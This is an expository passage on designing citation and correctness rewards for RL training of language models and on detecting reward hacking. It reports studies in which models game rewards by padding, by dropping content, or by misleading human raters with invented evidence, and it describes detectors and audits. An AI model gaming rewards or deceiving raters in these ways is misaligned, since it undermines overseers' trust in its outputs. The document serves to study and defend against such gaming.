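According to *CTRL-RAG* (2026), a method for training models to stay faithful to retrieved documents, the usual way to combine citation and correctness rewards is a weighted sum. With weight w on support and 1 − w on coverage, A scores 0.8 at any weight and B scores 0.1 + 0.9w, so B scores higher once w exceeds about 0.78. This threshold depends on how good A, the fuller answer, is. If A had a support rate of only 0.6, B would score higher from a weight of about 0.64, so a weight that is safe on easy questions can be too high on hard ones.

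A small weight isn't always safe either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight rollouts on a hard question all have zero coverage, and two have a support rate of 1 while the rest have 0. With a weight of 0.1 on support, those two rollouts earn 0.1 each, the standard deviation is about 0.043, and their advantage is 1.73. A weight of 0.5 would give them the same advantage. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weight on the extra reward cancels out when no answer in a group achieves the main goal.

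A product stops B from getting the highest reward, because perfect support can't make up for low coverage. But if every rollout has zero coverage, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A product also treats its two factors alike. An answer with full coverage and half its claims unsupported scores 0.5, the same as C, although C is much safer for a patient to read. Finally, a product depends on what its factors measure. Ji and colleagues used a product as their medical reward, but its base part hardly measured coverage, so short answers still did well.

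A gate gives credit for one quality only if the answer passes a test on another. In the table, C beats A because coverage above the threshold earns no extra credit. A threshold of 0.7 would exclude C, but the model would learn nothing from questions where it never reaches 0.7.

Developers of search agents disagree about whether to reward good searching when the final answer is wrong. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) gives its extra rewards, for running several searches and for merging the evidence, only when the final answer is correct. *S^3-R1* (2026) objects that when an agent searches perfectly but makes a mistake in the last step, a reward of zero penalizes the good searches too. It averages correctness with the share of the necessary documents that the agent found. This gives 0.5 both to an agent that finds all the documents but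 answers wrongly and to one that finds none but guesses correctly.

### Counting supported claims with F1 at K

All these rules need a measure of coverage, but most questions come without a list of the facts a good answer contains. F1 at K needs no such list because it measures coverage by counting supported claims. Precision is the support rate, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. The score is the F1 of the two. With K = 10, an answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.80 and an answer consisting of one supported claim scores 0.18, the same as A and B in the table.

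This prevents very short answers but rewards padding. Adding two trivial supported claims to the ten-claim answer raises its score to 0.91, and ten trivial claims alone score 1. A fixed K of 10 also rewards the model for adding eight superfluous facts when a question needs only two, and gives it no reason to go past ten when a question needs thirty. The three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also counted supported claims, and needed a separate term for relevance.

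A count works better if the claims have to match a known list. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, report F1 at 5 for the list questions of QAMPARI, where a trivial statement gets no credit. When the model must use every claim in its prompt, they compute an ordinary F1 against those claims. For summaries and answers from retrieved passages, they allow omissions and measure only precision, so B would get a perfect score. They leave instruction following to a separate test.

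Their training method avoids always favoring short answers. They delete some of the claims in a prompt and have the model write a second answer from what remains. Training can then reward the fuller answer for the full prompt, or the reduced answer for the reduced prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 on the tasks that require every claim rose from 69.1% to 91.0%. The method needs reference answers, so it doesn't solve the problem for open questions.

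### When a sum goes wrong in training

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two models on ASQA and ELI5. The reward was an equally weighted sum of citation quality and correctness, which the formulas above show to be risky. On ELI5, correctness is again the share of three reference statements found in the answer, so it measures coverage. The last column shows their remedy, which changes the weights during training.

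| | Before training | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| ELI5 correctness | 22.2 | 18.0 | 23.5 |
| ELI5 citations | 39.0 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| ASQA correctness | 52.1 | 58.8 | 63.9 |
| ASQA citations | 57.9 | 82.8 | 89.6 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| ELI5 correctness | 21.7 | 14.8 | 65.3 |
| ELI5 citations | 38.9 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| ASQA correctness | 45.8 | 60.0 | 66.1 |
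| ASQA citations | 54.7 | 90.3 | 93.8 |

With equal weights, both models improved on every measure in ASQA, but on ELI5 their citations got better while their answers covered less. The ELI5 percentages fit a test of 200 questions, so Qwen's answers covered 25 fewer of the 600 statements, a drop that could partly be chance. Llama's covered 41 fewer.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the drift to how quickly each reward improves. When the rewards are summed, a correct but badly cited answer gets the same score as a wrong but well-cited one. If good citations are easier to learn, early training fills the groups with well-cited wrong answers and leaves few correct ones to reinforce, even when neither reward contains an error.

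Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, sets each reward's weight by multiplying three numbers, which measure how far the reward lags behind the average, how much it fluctuates, and how little it has improved recently. Suppose citations average 0.8 and correctness 0.2, and the two rewards are equally stable and not improving. With the paper's default settings, correctness would get a weight of about 1.8 and citations 0.2.

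Llama's correctness on ELI5 rose to 65.3, three times its starting value, while Qwen's ended barely above where it began. This one score accounts for about three quarters of Llama's overall gain over equal weights. Yuan and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the increase could reflect much better answers or a weakness in the automatic measure. The improvements on ASQA are smaller and appear in both models, which makes them easier to believe.

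Adaptive weights also don't depend on why a reward lags. If the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, correctness stays low however well the model writes, and the method keeps shifting weight away from citations. A model might then learn to state correct facts from memory with poor support. Yuan and colleagues warn that the method doesn't check whether the rewards are valid.

Li and colleagues studied the same kind of failure in mathematics and programming, where correctness is easy to verify. In one experiment, they combined a reward for correctness with a reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on new problems.

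| Reward | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length (tokens) | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum, 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Credit only if both are met | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

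Under the first three combined rewards, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only a nine-token guess. The third reward's failure is the most surprising because it is the same as a product when the individual rewards are 0 or 1. It probably failed because it gives nothing for a correct long solution. At the start, almost no answers were both correct and short, so mostly lucky guesses were rewarded. A product of support and correctness could fail similarly if the model rarely achieves both, because a correct answer with a missing citation would receive no more reward than a wrong one.

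No fixed weight was reliably safe. When the extra reward was for negative final answers, the 0.9 and 0.1 weights barely harmed the 4-billion-parameter model, which solved 61.6% of problems, but reduced the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 4.0%. Normalizing each reward separately, as Zhang, Fan and colleagues did for their abstaining agent, didn't prevent the collapse either.

Li and colleagues also analyse a simplified model of GRPO in which one behaviour always earns the extra reward and the other earns the main reward only some of the time. They prove that any rule that treats the two rewards alike, and gives some credit for earning just one, drives the policy to the easier behaviour, even if the policy initially prefers the other. Real training is noisier, but the experiments mostly agree with this result. Support is often the easier reward for a cited answer, because a trivial claim earns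 it almost every time.

Their remedy is the gate in the last row:

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × extra reward) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets 0.5, or 1 if it is also short. This reward recovered most of the lost accuracy, but not the last 5 points. Li and colleagues choose which reward should act as the gate by training briefly on each one alone and picking the one that moves the model least from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. They picked correctness every time. This method might be less reliable for citations, since training on a support reward might hardly move a model that already pads or copies.

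### Rewarding citations only for correct answers

Zhang, Lv and colleagues apply almost the same formula to CaRR, the citation reward for their search agents. Take this invented question: which actress was born in the city that hosted the 1912 Summer Olympics and starred in a 1930 film of a play by Eugene O'Neill? The answer is Greta Garbo. Before training, a language model splits the question into single facts and marks what the agent has to find:

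1. The city hosted the 1912 Summer Olympics.
2. The actress was born in the city.
3. The film came out in 1930 and is based on a play by O'Neill.
4. The actress starred in the film.

An LLM judge then tests each fact in three steps. First, the agent's final response must name everything the fact refers to, here Stockholm, *Anna Christie* or Garbo. Second, the cited pages must support the fact with those names filled in. Third, a chain of other supported facts must link the fact to the final answer. If the agent cites a page about the Stockholm Olympics but nothing about Garbo's birthplace, fact 1 is supported but not linked to her, so it doesn't count.

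The training algorithm, C-GRPO, combines the share of facts that pass all three steps with the correctness of the answer:

reward = (1 − α) × O + α × O × F / F_max.

O is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. F is the share of facts that pass, F_max is the highest share in the group, and α is 0.3. A rollout that identifies Garbo from the film alone passes two of the four facts. If another rollout in the group passes all four, it scores 1 and the first scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A wrong answer scores 0, however well the agent cites it. Apart from the division by F_max, this formula is the gate of Li and colleagues with λ = 3/7.

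If every rollout in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in the citation part. GRPO's normalization cancels the weight on that part, so the difference counts in full. This cancellation is a problem when the rewards are summed, but it is harmless here because every answer has already achieved the main goal of being correct.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers. They trained agents with each method under a limit of 64,000 tokens per rollout and tested them with a limit of 128,000. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 30-billion-parameter agent on four sets of hard search questions.

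| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Correct answers only | With the citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 20.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 54.3 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| GAIA | 50.8 | 51.1 | 56.3 |

These scores count correct final answers, so citing more pages can't raise them directly. The tests also used a different judge model from the one used in training. The gain over ordinary GRPO appears on all four tests, and in a 4-billion-parameter agent too, which makes it one of the more convincing cases of a citation reward improving something other than citations.

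Training on correct answers alone also seemed to encourage shortcuts. The agent made fewer and fewer tool calls during this training, apart from one slight rise. In the examples that Zhang, Lv and colleagues examined, it tended to find an answer from the last few conditions of a question without checking the others. With the citation reward, tool calls fell at first and then kept rising. On BrowseComp, the agent trained only on correct answers did worse than before training when it had twice the room to search, which suggests that it wasn't making fewer calls simply because it searched more efficiently.

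On BrowseComp questions that all the agents solved, training on correct answers alone reduced the number of supported facts from 6.2 to 5.3 out of about 10. The citation reward raised it to 6.6, but still only about half of the facts passed all three steps.

The team also removed parts of the method from the smaller agent. Averaged over the four tests, the scores were:

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter agent | Average score |
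|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 30.3 |
| Correct answers only | 28.7 |
| Full method | 36.6 |
| Without requiring names | 34.3 |
| Without requiring a link to the answer | 31.9 |
| Citation reward for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

Removing the gate eliminated the entire benefit. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct and earns 1, three are wrong but well cited and earn 0.3, and four exceed the length limit and earn 0. The average reward is 0.24, so training reinforces the three wrong answers along with the correct one, because they all score above the average. Zhang, Lv and colleagues say such groups are common early in training.

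They report that without the link requirement, the agent learned to find things that fit isolated facts but had nothing to do with its answer. They are describing gaming in an actual training run, though they don't give a count. The weight α also affected the results, with an average of 30.8 at 0.1 and 32.4 at 0.5. They don't report repeated training runs, so the exact ranking of the weights is uncertain.

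CaRR depends on knowing the right answer. The training used 2,234 artificial questions that have short answers and list the facts to verify. Zhang, Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not carry over directly to training on open questions, where some requirements are unstated. The trained agent did write better research reports, scoring 42.0 on DeepResearch Bench compared with 39.3 for ordinary GRPO. But that test grades qualities such as insight and readability, so the gain doesn't show that their citations were better.

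CaRR also can't detect several faults in the answer itself. Because the judge pools the cited pages, it can't detect a citation attached to the wrong sentence. It doesn't check any claim that isn't on the list of facts. An agent could also guess the answer first and look for supporting pages afterwards. A person who checked the judge's verdicts on 164 facts agreed with 95.1% of them, but the sample came from ten rollouts of the agent before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge was on what the agent wrote after that training.

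### Adding precision to a coverage reward

For open questions, a list of criteria can replace the known answer. A reward for meeting as many criteria as possible measures only coverage, and it fails in the opposite way to a support reward. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with such a reward, and the model's answers became almost four times as long. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred them to the original model's answers in only 3.1% of cases.

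Their method, FORK, adds a measure of precision. It splits the answer into sentences, and a language model identifies which sentences help to meet which criteria. FORK divides one point of credit for each criterion equally among the sentences that help to meet it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the language model sets for that answer. Precision is the share of sentences that are necessary and factually correct. The reward is the F1 score of precision and coverage, or a variant that gives one of them more weight.

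Suppose the criteria for the question about leaves are to explain the loss of green, the yellows and the reds. An answer explains the loss of green in one sentence, repeats it in another, explains the yellows, and mentions maple syrup. The two sentences on green get half a point each, the one on the yellows gets 1, and the one on syrup gets 0. With a threshold of 0.5, precision is 3/4, coverage is 2/3 and the reward is 0.71. With a threshold of 0.6, both sentences on green fail and the reward drops to 0.36. Sharing the credit discourages repetition, but it can make the original sentence fail along with the copy.

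| Medical questions | Coverage of the criteria | Precision | Preferred over the original model | Length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 1 |
| Coverage reward | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 1.5 |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage and removed most of the padding. The paper's summary reports that preference improved from 10.6% to 68.0%, but the 10.6% is the rate for another method that adds criteria during training. On science questions, where the coverage reward had done less damage, a version of FORK that gives coverage slightly more weight raised the preference rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

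Ryu and colleagues also tried replacing the F1 score with a plain average of precision and coverage. Coverage fell from 32.5 to 26.2, while precision rose by only 2 points. They observed that higher precision made up for lower coverage during training, the same trade-off that lets B beat A in a weighted sum.

FORK doesn't use citations. Its language model judges whether a sentence is true without comparing it with a source, so an accurate sentence with a misleading citation gets full credit. A version for cited answers could instead check whether the cited source supports the sentence, but it would still treat a useful sentence as padding if it met none of the criteria. Judgments of necessity are also less reliable than judgments of factual correctness. In a test on 40 answers, the training judge's verdicts had a correlation with those of three stronger models of 0.53 for necessity and 0.70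 for factual correctness.

### Rejecting evasive answers

A simpler safeguard is to reject answers that don't respond to the request. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that does this, the same one on which the models trained by Wang, Yang and colleagues gave shorter and shorter answers. LLM judges first decide whether an answer is "eligible", meaning that it sufficiently addresses the request. An ineligible answer counts as inaccurate even if the supplied document fully supports it.

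In one of their examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer says only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this statement, but the answer is ineligible because it doesn't give the user any of the reasons.

The test catches empty answers but not a gradual loss of content. An answer that gives two of five reasons may well count as addressing the request, and then it scores the same as one that gives all five. Many of the trained Qwen3-4B's shortened answers would probably pass because they still made several claims.

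The eligibility check also can't correct errors in the support check that follows. Jacovi and colleagues chose the best of seven prompts for each of three judges and compared the judges with human labels. Even with those prompts, the judges accepted 32% to 56% of the answers that contained an unsupported claim. The benchmark averages the three judges' scores, which reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences but not of errors they share.

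*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test for questions about images. People list the essential facts for each question, and an answer counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (64.7% of answers compared with 57.3%), while Gemini covered the essential facts more often (68.4% compared with 59.9%). GPT-5 met both conditions in 44.1% of answers and Gemini in 46.1%. When Cheng and colleagues checked the automatic judge, they required coverage of only half the essential facts, so a model could omit the rest and still pass. Both FACTS tests evaluate finished models, and their effect as training rewards is unknown.

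### Rewarding a known citation

*ATTRICITE* rewards a model only for finding the paper that a passage's author cited, rather than combining several rewards. The model searches the Semantic Scholar database and selects one paper. It gets no reward for extra citations, vague claims or copied text, and it can't invent a reference because it has to choose from its search results.

After training on only 350 passages, Qwen3-4B found the right paper for 59.8% of 299 test passages, up from 49.4%. All three test runs of the trained model scored higher than all three of the original. The test passages came from papers published a year later than those in the training set, and none of the correct papers had appeared in training, so the gain is unlikely to come from memorizing the training answers. For comparison, a program that searched for each passage's first eight content words and took the top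 result reached 35.5%.

The model is rewarded for citing the same paper as the author, even when the author chose badly. If the author credits a result to a review article, a model that finds the original experiment gets no reward, although many readers would prefer that source. If the author cited a paper that doesn't support the passage, the model gets full credit for repeating the mistake. *ATTRICITE* leaves both problems to later steps, which would check whether the paper supports the claim and allow for other valid sources.

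## Detecting gaming with independent checkers and human spot checks

A better reward reduces the incentive to game citation scores, but developers still have to find out whether a trained model does it. Grading the model with the same checker used in training, as in the medical study by Ji and colleagues, can't reveal this reliably because the checker makes the same mistakes in the test. Testing on new questions doesn't help, since bad habits can carry over to them as easily as good ones.

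An unchanged checker can also become less accurate when the model's claims change, as in the blind-spot calculation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, a checker rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### What to record during training

Developers can track several measures alongside the reward by testing the model on the same questions at regular checkpoints. For each measure, a certain pattern suggests gaming, but that pattern can also have a harmless cause.

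| Measure | Warning sign | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Answers get much shorter | The model dropped padding or unsupported claims |
| Citations per sentence | The number rises but coverage doesn't | More claims have independent confirmation |
| Source overlap and density | Copied stretches get longer | The questions call for exact wording |
| Searches per question | The model stops searching | It finds the same evidence with fewer searches |
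| Coverage | It falls while the support rate rises | The sources don't contain the missing information |
| Score from a second checker | It rises much less than the training checker's score | The second checker is worse at the subject |

The measures are most useful together. If answers get shorter and the support rate rises, steady coverage suggests that the model cut padding, while falling coverage suggests that it cut content. Developers also need to compare these measurements with those for a model trained without the citation reward.

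The second checker should come from a different developer and must not be used in any training decision. If a team picks the best of twenty checkpoints by the second checker's score, it also selects for that checker's errors. Adding more judges helps less when they make the same errors. If three judges each wrongly accept 10% of unsupported claims, and their errors are independent, all three accept only 0.1%. If all three wrongly accept the same claims, the figure stays at 10%. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading LLM judges were worth only about two independent votes.

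Another test is to reword the answers and score them again. The same survey describes a model trained on a reward that graded its reasoning step by step. When researchers rephrased its responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. Developers could do the same with cited answers, but because some checkers also reject faithful paraphrases, developers would have to reword the untrained model's answers too and compare how far the two sets of scores fall.

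### One judge in training, three in evaluation

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with one LLM judge and evaluated them with three others. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the training judge considered met, with no separate score for citations. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The three evaluation judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different developer. The panel was not fully independent of the training judges, because OpenAI made both of them and GPT-5.4.

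Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The "exploitation rate" is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel judges rejected. If the training judge newly credits ten equally important criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
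|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Exploitation rates also rose by about 25 percentage points in larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

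Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 criteria that judges had wrongly credited by type of error. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A citation checker could make the same errors, for example by accepting a source that supports only half of a claim.

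The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. The team compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1 in the two fields. The panel was no better than the strong judge by this measure, so some of the credits it rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored only a few points lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, even though training with it led to much more exploitation.

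The panel compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model, once with the rubric and once without it, to separate bad judging from a bad rubric. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults.

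The wording of the prompts probably exaggerates this reversal. The prompt without the rubric told the judges to score a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes, which counts against the kind of answer the rubric encouraged. The team also didn't ask people to compare the answers. Still, a second judge that applied the same rubric would have missed the loss of relevance and conciseness, so an independent evaluation needs different criteria as well as a different judge.

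A panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unaided. Across the four main runs, this signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, developers could have used the signal to stop training in time, whereas the training reward gave no warning. The team didn't test it with a citation reward.

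### Planting a bias to see when gaming starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when gaming begins, which makes it hard to test a method for detecting it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases in the reward. Their system, CHERRL, computes

reward = score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0).

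The planted features were particular words or phrases, friendly closing remarks, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. The team counted gaming as having started once the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. Because the starting point depends on the thresholds, they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

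The table compares these starting points with estimates from three detectors, which received the answers but not the ordinary judge's separate score. All numbers are training steps.

| Planted feature and task | Start of gaming | Detection agent | Claude Code with Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing, HealthBench | 68 | 75 | 90 | missed |
| Particular phrase, HealthBench | 91 | 86 | 110 | missed |
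| Particular words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Fixed format, instructions | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 454 | 450 | missed |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |

The detection agent is a language model with tools for sampling answers and computing statistics. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it appears at different training steps, and then narrows down when it began. Its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average, mainly because of the format run, where the feature spread gradually. Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, was off by about 46 steps when it used the Opus model. The fixed monitor judged a few answers from each of 16 steps without comparing the steps, and it missed three of the six runs. Giving the monitor the reward as well didn't help.

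These results may be too optimistic for citation rewards, because a misleading citation looks normal until someone opens the source, whereas a stock phrase is visible in the text. Wang, Hao and colleagues also report no detector results for the two runs without gaming, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. In the run with friendly closings, the detection agent was only seven steps late but wrongly attributed the gaming to padding with comments about the answer.

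Gaming started earlier when the planted feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took more than 450 steps to spread. If the same is true of citation rewards, extra citations and copied text should spread early, because well-supported answers often contain them.

The experiment also shows the risk of relying on a general benchmark. The model that learned self-praise on the instruction tasks scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by an LLM, it scored 10.5, almost the same as its 10.3 before training.

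For human audits, Wang, Hao and colleagues recommend counting how often a suspected habit appears at a few widely spaced checkpoints, then reading more answers from the period in which it spreads. Comparing only the beginning and the end doesn't show when a problem started. In an early trial, an agent that mostly compared the two put the start of gaming at step 631 instead of 116.

### A student audit of citations from memory

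Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, audited a model trained directly on a citation reward. The work is coursework by a Stanford student, so it deserves less weight than a larger study. Goyal used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite real papers from memory in medical answers. A program looks up each reference in two scholarly databases, and the reward is

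(real references − 2 × invented references) / all references − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation).

An answer without references gets −1. On 40 test questions, with four answers to each, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% at the best checkpoint. The average number of references per answer changed little, from 7.2 to 7.7. Goyal then ran six tests for gaming:

| Test | Result |
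|---|---|
| Reusing the same references for many questions | The five most common made up 1.6% of references before and after training |
| Duplicate references within an answer | About 10% throughout |
| Citation markers that don't match the reference list | None |
| Four or more citations on one sentence | None |
| References in answers with a positive reward | 2.5 on average before training, 7.5 after |
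| Answers with only invented references | Fell from 39% to 28% |

The fourth test rules out one kind of citation stuffing, at least in these 160 answers. The fifth test is much weaker than it looks, because only three answers (1.9%) had a positive reward before training and four (2.5%) did afterwards.

The audit also shows that the model didn't use an obvious loophole, which was to cite nothing. Goyal set the reward for an answer without references at −1 to discourage such answers, but the average answer scored even lower, at −1.56 before training and −1.31 at the best checkpoint. Under this formula, citing gives a better score only if at least a third of the references are real.

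An audit like this can rule out only the habits it tests for. None of the six tests measures whether a cited paper is relevant to the question. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model cited well-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The share of references with a DOI, the standard identifier for a paper, fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal interprets this as greater care, since an invented DOI often leads to the wrong paper, but leaving out DOIs also makes real references harder to look up. Goyal measured the improvement with the same program that supplied the reward, and on the same 40 questions used to choose the best checkpoint, so the true gain may be smaller.

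### How many answers to check by hand

People who read a random sample of answers may notice habits that no one thought to measure. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of all answers, the chance that a sample of n answers includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a behaviour occurs in 2% of answers, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of including at least one example. Raising the chance to 95% takes 149 answers. Even when the sample includes an example, the reader still has to recognize it.

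A sample without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If 200 answers contain no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%, the value of p for which (1 − p)^200 = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same result. The bound is much higher for small samples. Goyal's program accepted 35 of the 47 references in one test, and none of those 35 were invented. At most 12 of the references can therefore have been invented, and even with 12, the upper bound on the program's rate of false acceptance is 22%.

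Human labels can also correct the checker's overall figure. Suppose that the checker reports 94% support across a large test. People then label a random sample of the claims. The checker accepts 95% of this sample, but people accept only 83%. The checker therefore overstates support by 12 points on the sample, and the corrected estimate for the whole test is

94% − (95% − 83%) = 82%.

The result is 82% rather than 83% because the sample happened to contain slightly more claims that the checker accepts. If the checker and the people disagree on 14% of the claims, a sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about ±5 points. That is hardly better than using the human labels alone, but the correction becomes more precise when the checker agrees with people more often. The calculation treats the claims as independent, but claims from the same answer often fail together, so it is better to sample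 a few claims from each of many answers than many claims from a few answers.

Developers need human labels from both before and after training, like those Roit and colleagues collected for summaries, because the checker's errors can change. Suppose the checker reports 80% support before training and 94% after, but the corrected figures are 75% and 82%. The checker then shows a gain of 14 points, while the corrected gain is only 7.

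Sampling high-reward answers separately is useful because training reinforces them. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of all answers, and only in the tenth with the highest rewards, it occurs in 20% of that tenth. Reading ten answers from this group gives an 89% chance of finding it, slightly better than reading 100 random ones. With GRPO, picking the top answers to each question makes sense because the highest scores overall may come mostly from easy questions.

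The estimate of overall support must exclude this second sample, which contains more suspicious answers by design. The random sample is still needed because it can reveal faults that don't affect the reward.

### When human raters are wrong

Human raters make mistakes too, and a model can learn to exploit them during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training on rewards meant to reflect human preferences, a model was no more accurate on questions about long texts, but the share of its wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 24 percentage points. It had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The 24-point figure applies to models from 2024 or earlier, but raters checking citations could be misled in the same way if they judge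 how convincing an answer sounds and don't open the source.

Raters are harder to mislead if they see only the claim and the source, without the reward or the checker's verdict. Wang, Hao and colleagues took a similar precaution. Five of them labelled how strongly the planted habits appeared in 120 answers, without knowing the reward or the training step. All five agreed on 85 of the answers, and almost all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. Agreement would probably be lower for citations, where raters have to interpret a source and don't know in advance which fault to look for.

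Careful checking also takes time. Goyal points out that invented references contain subtle errors and that people have to search a database to confirm them. Deciding whether a long paper supports a claim takes even longer. At five minutes per citation, one person needs almost 17 hours to check 200. Fifty careful checks may be more useful than 200 hasty ones, but even if all 50 citations pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%.
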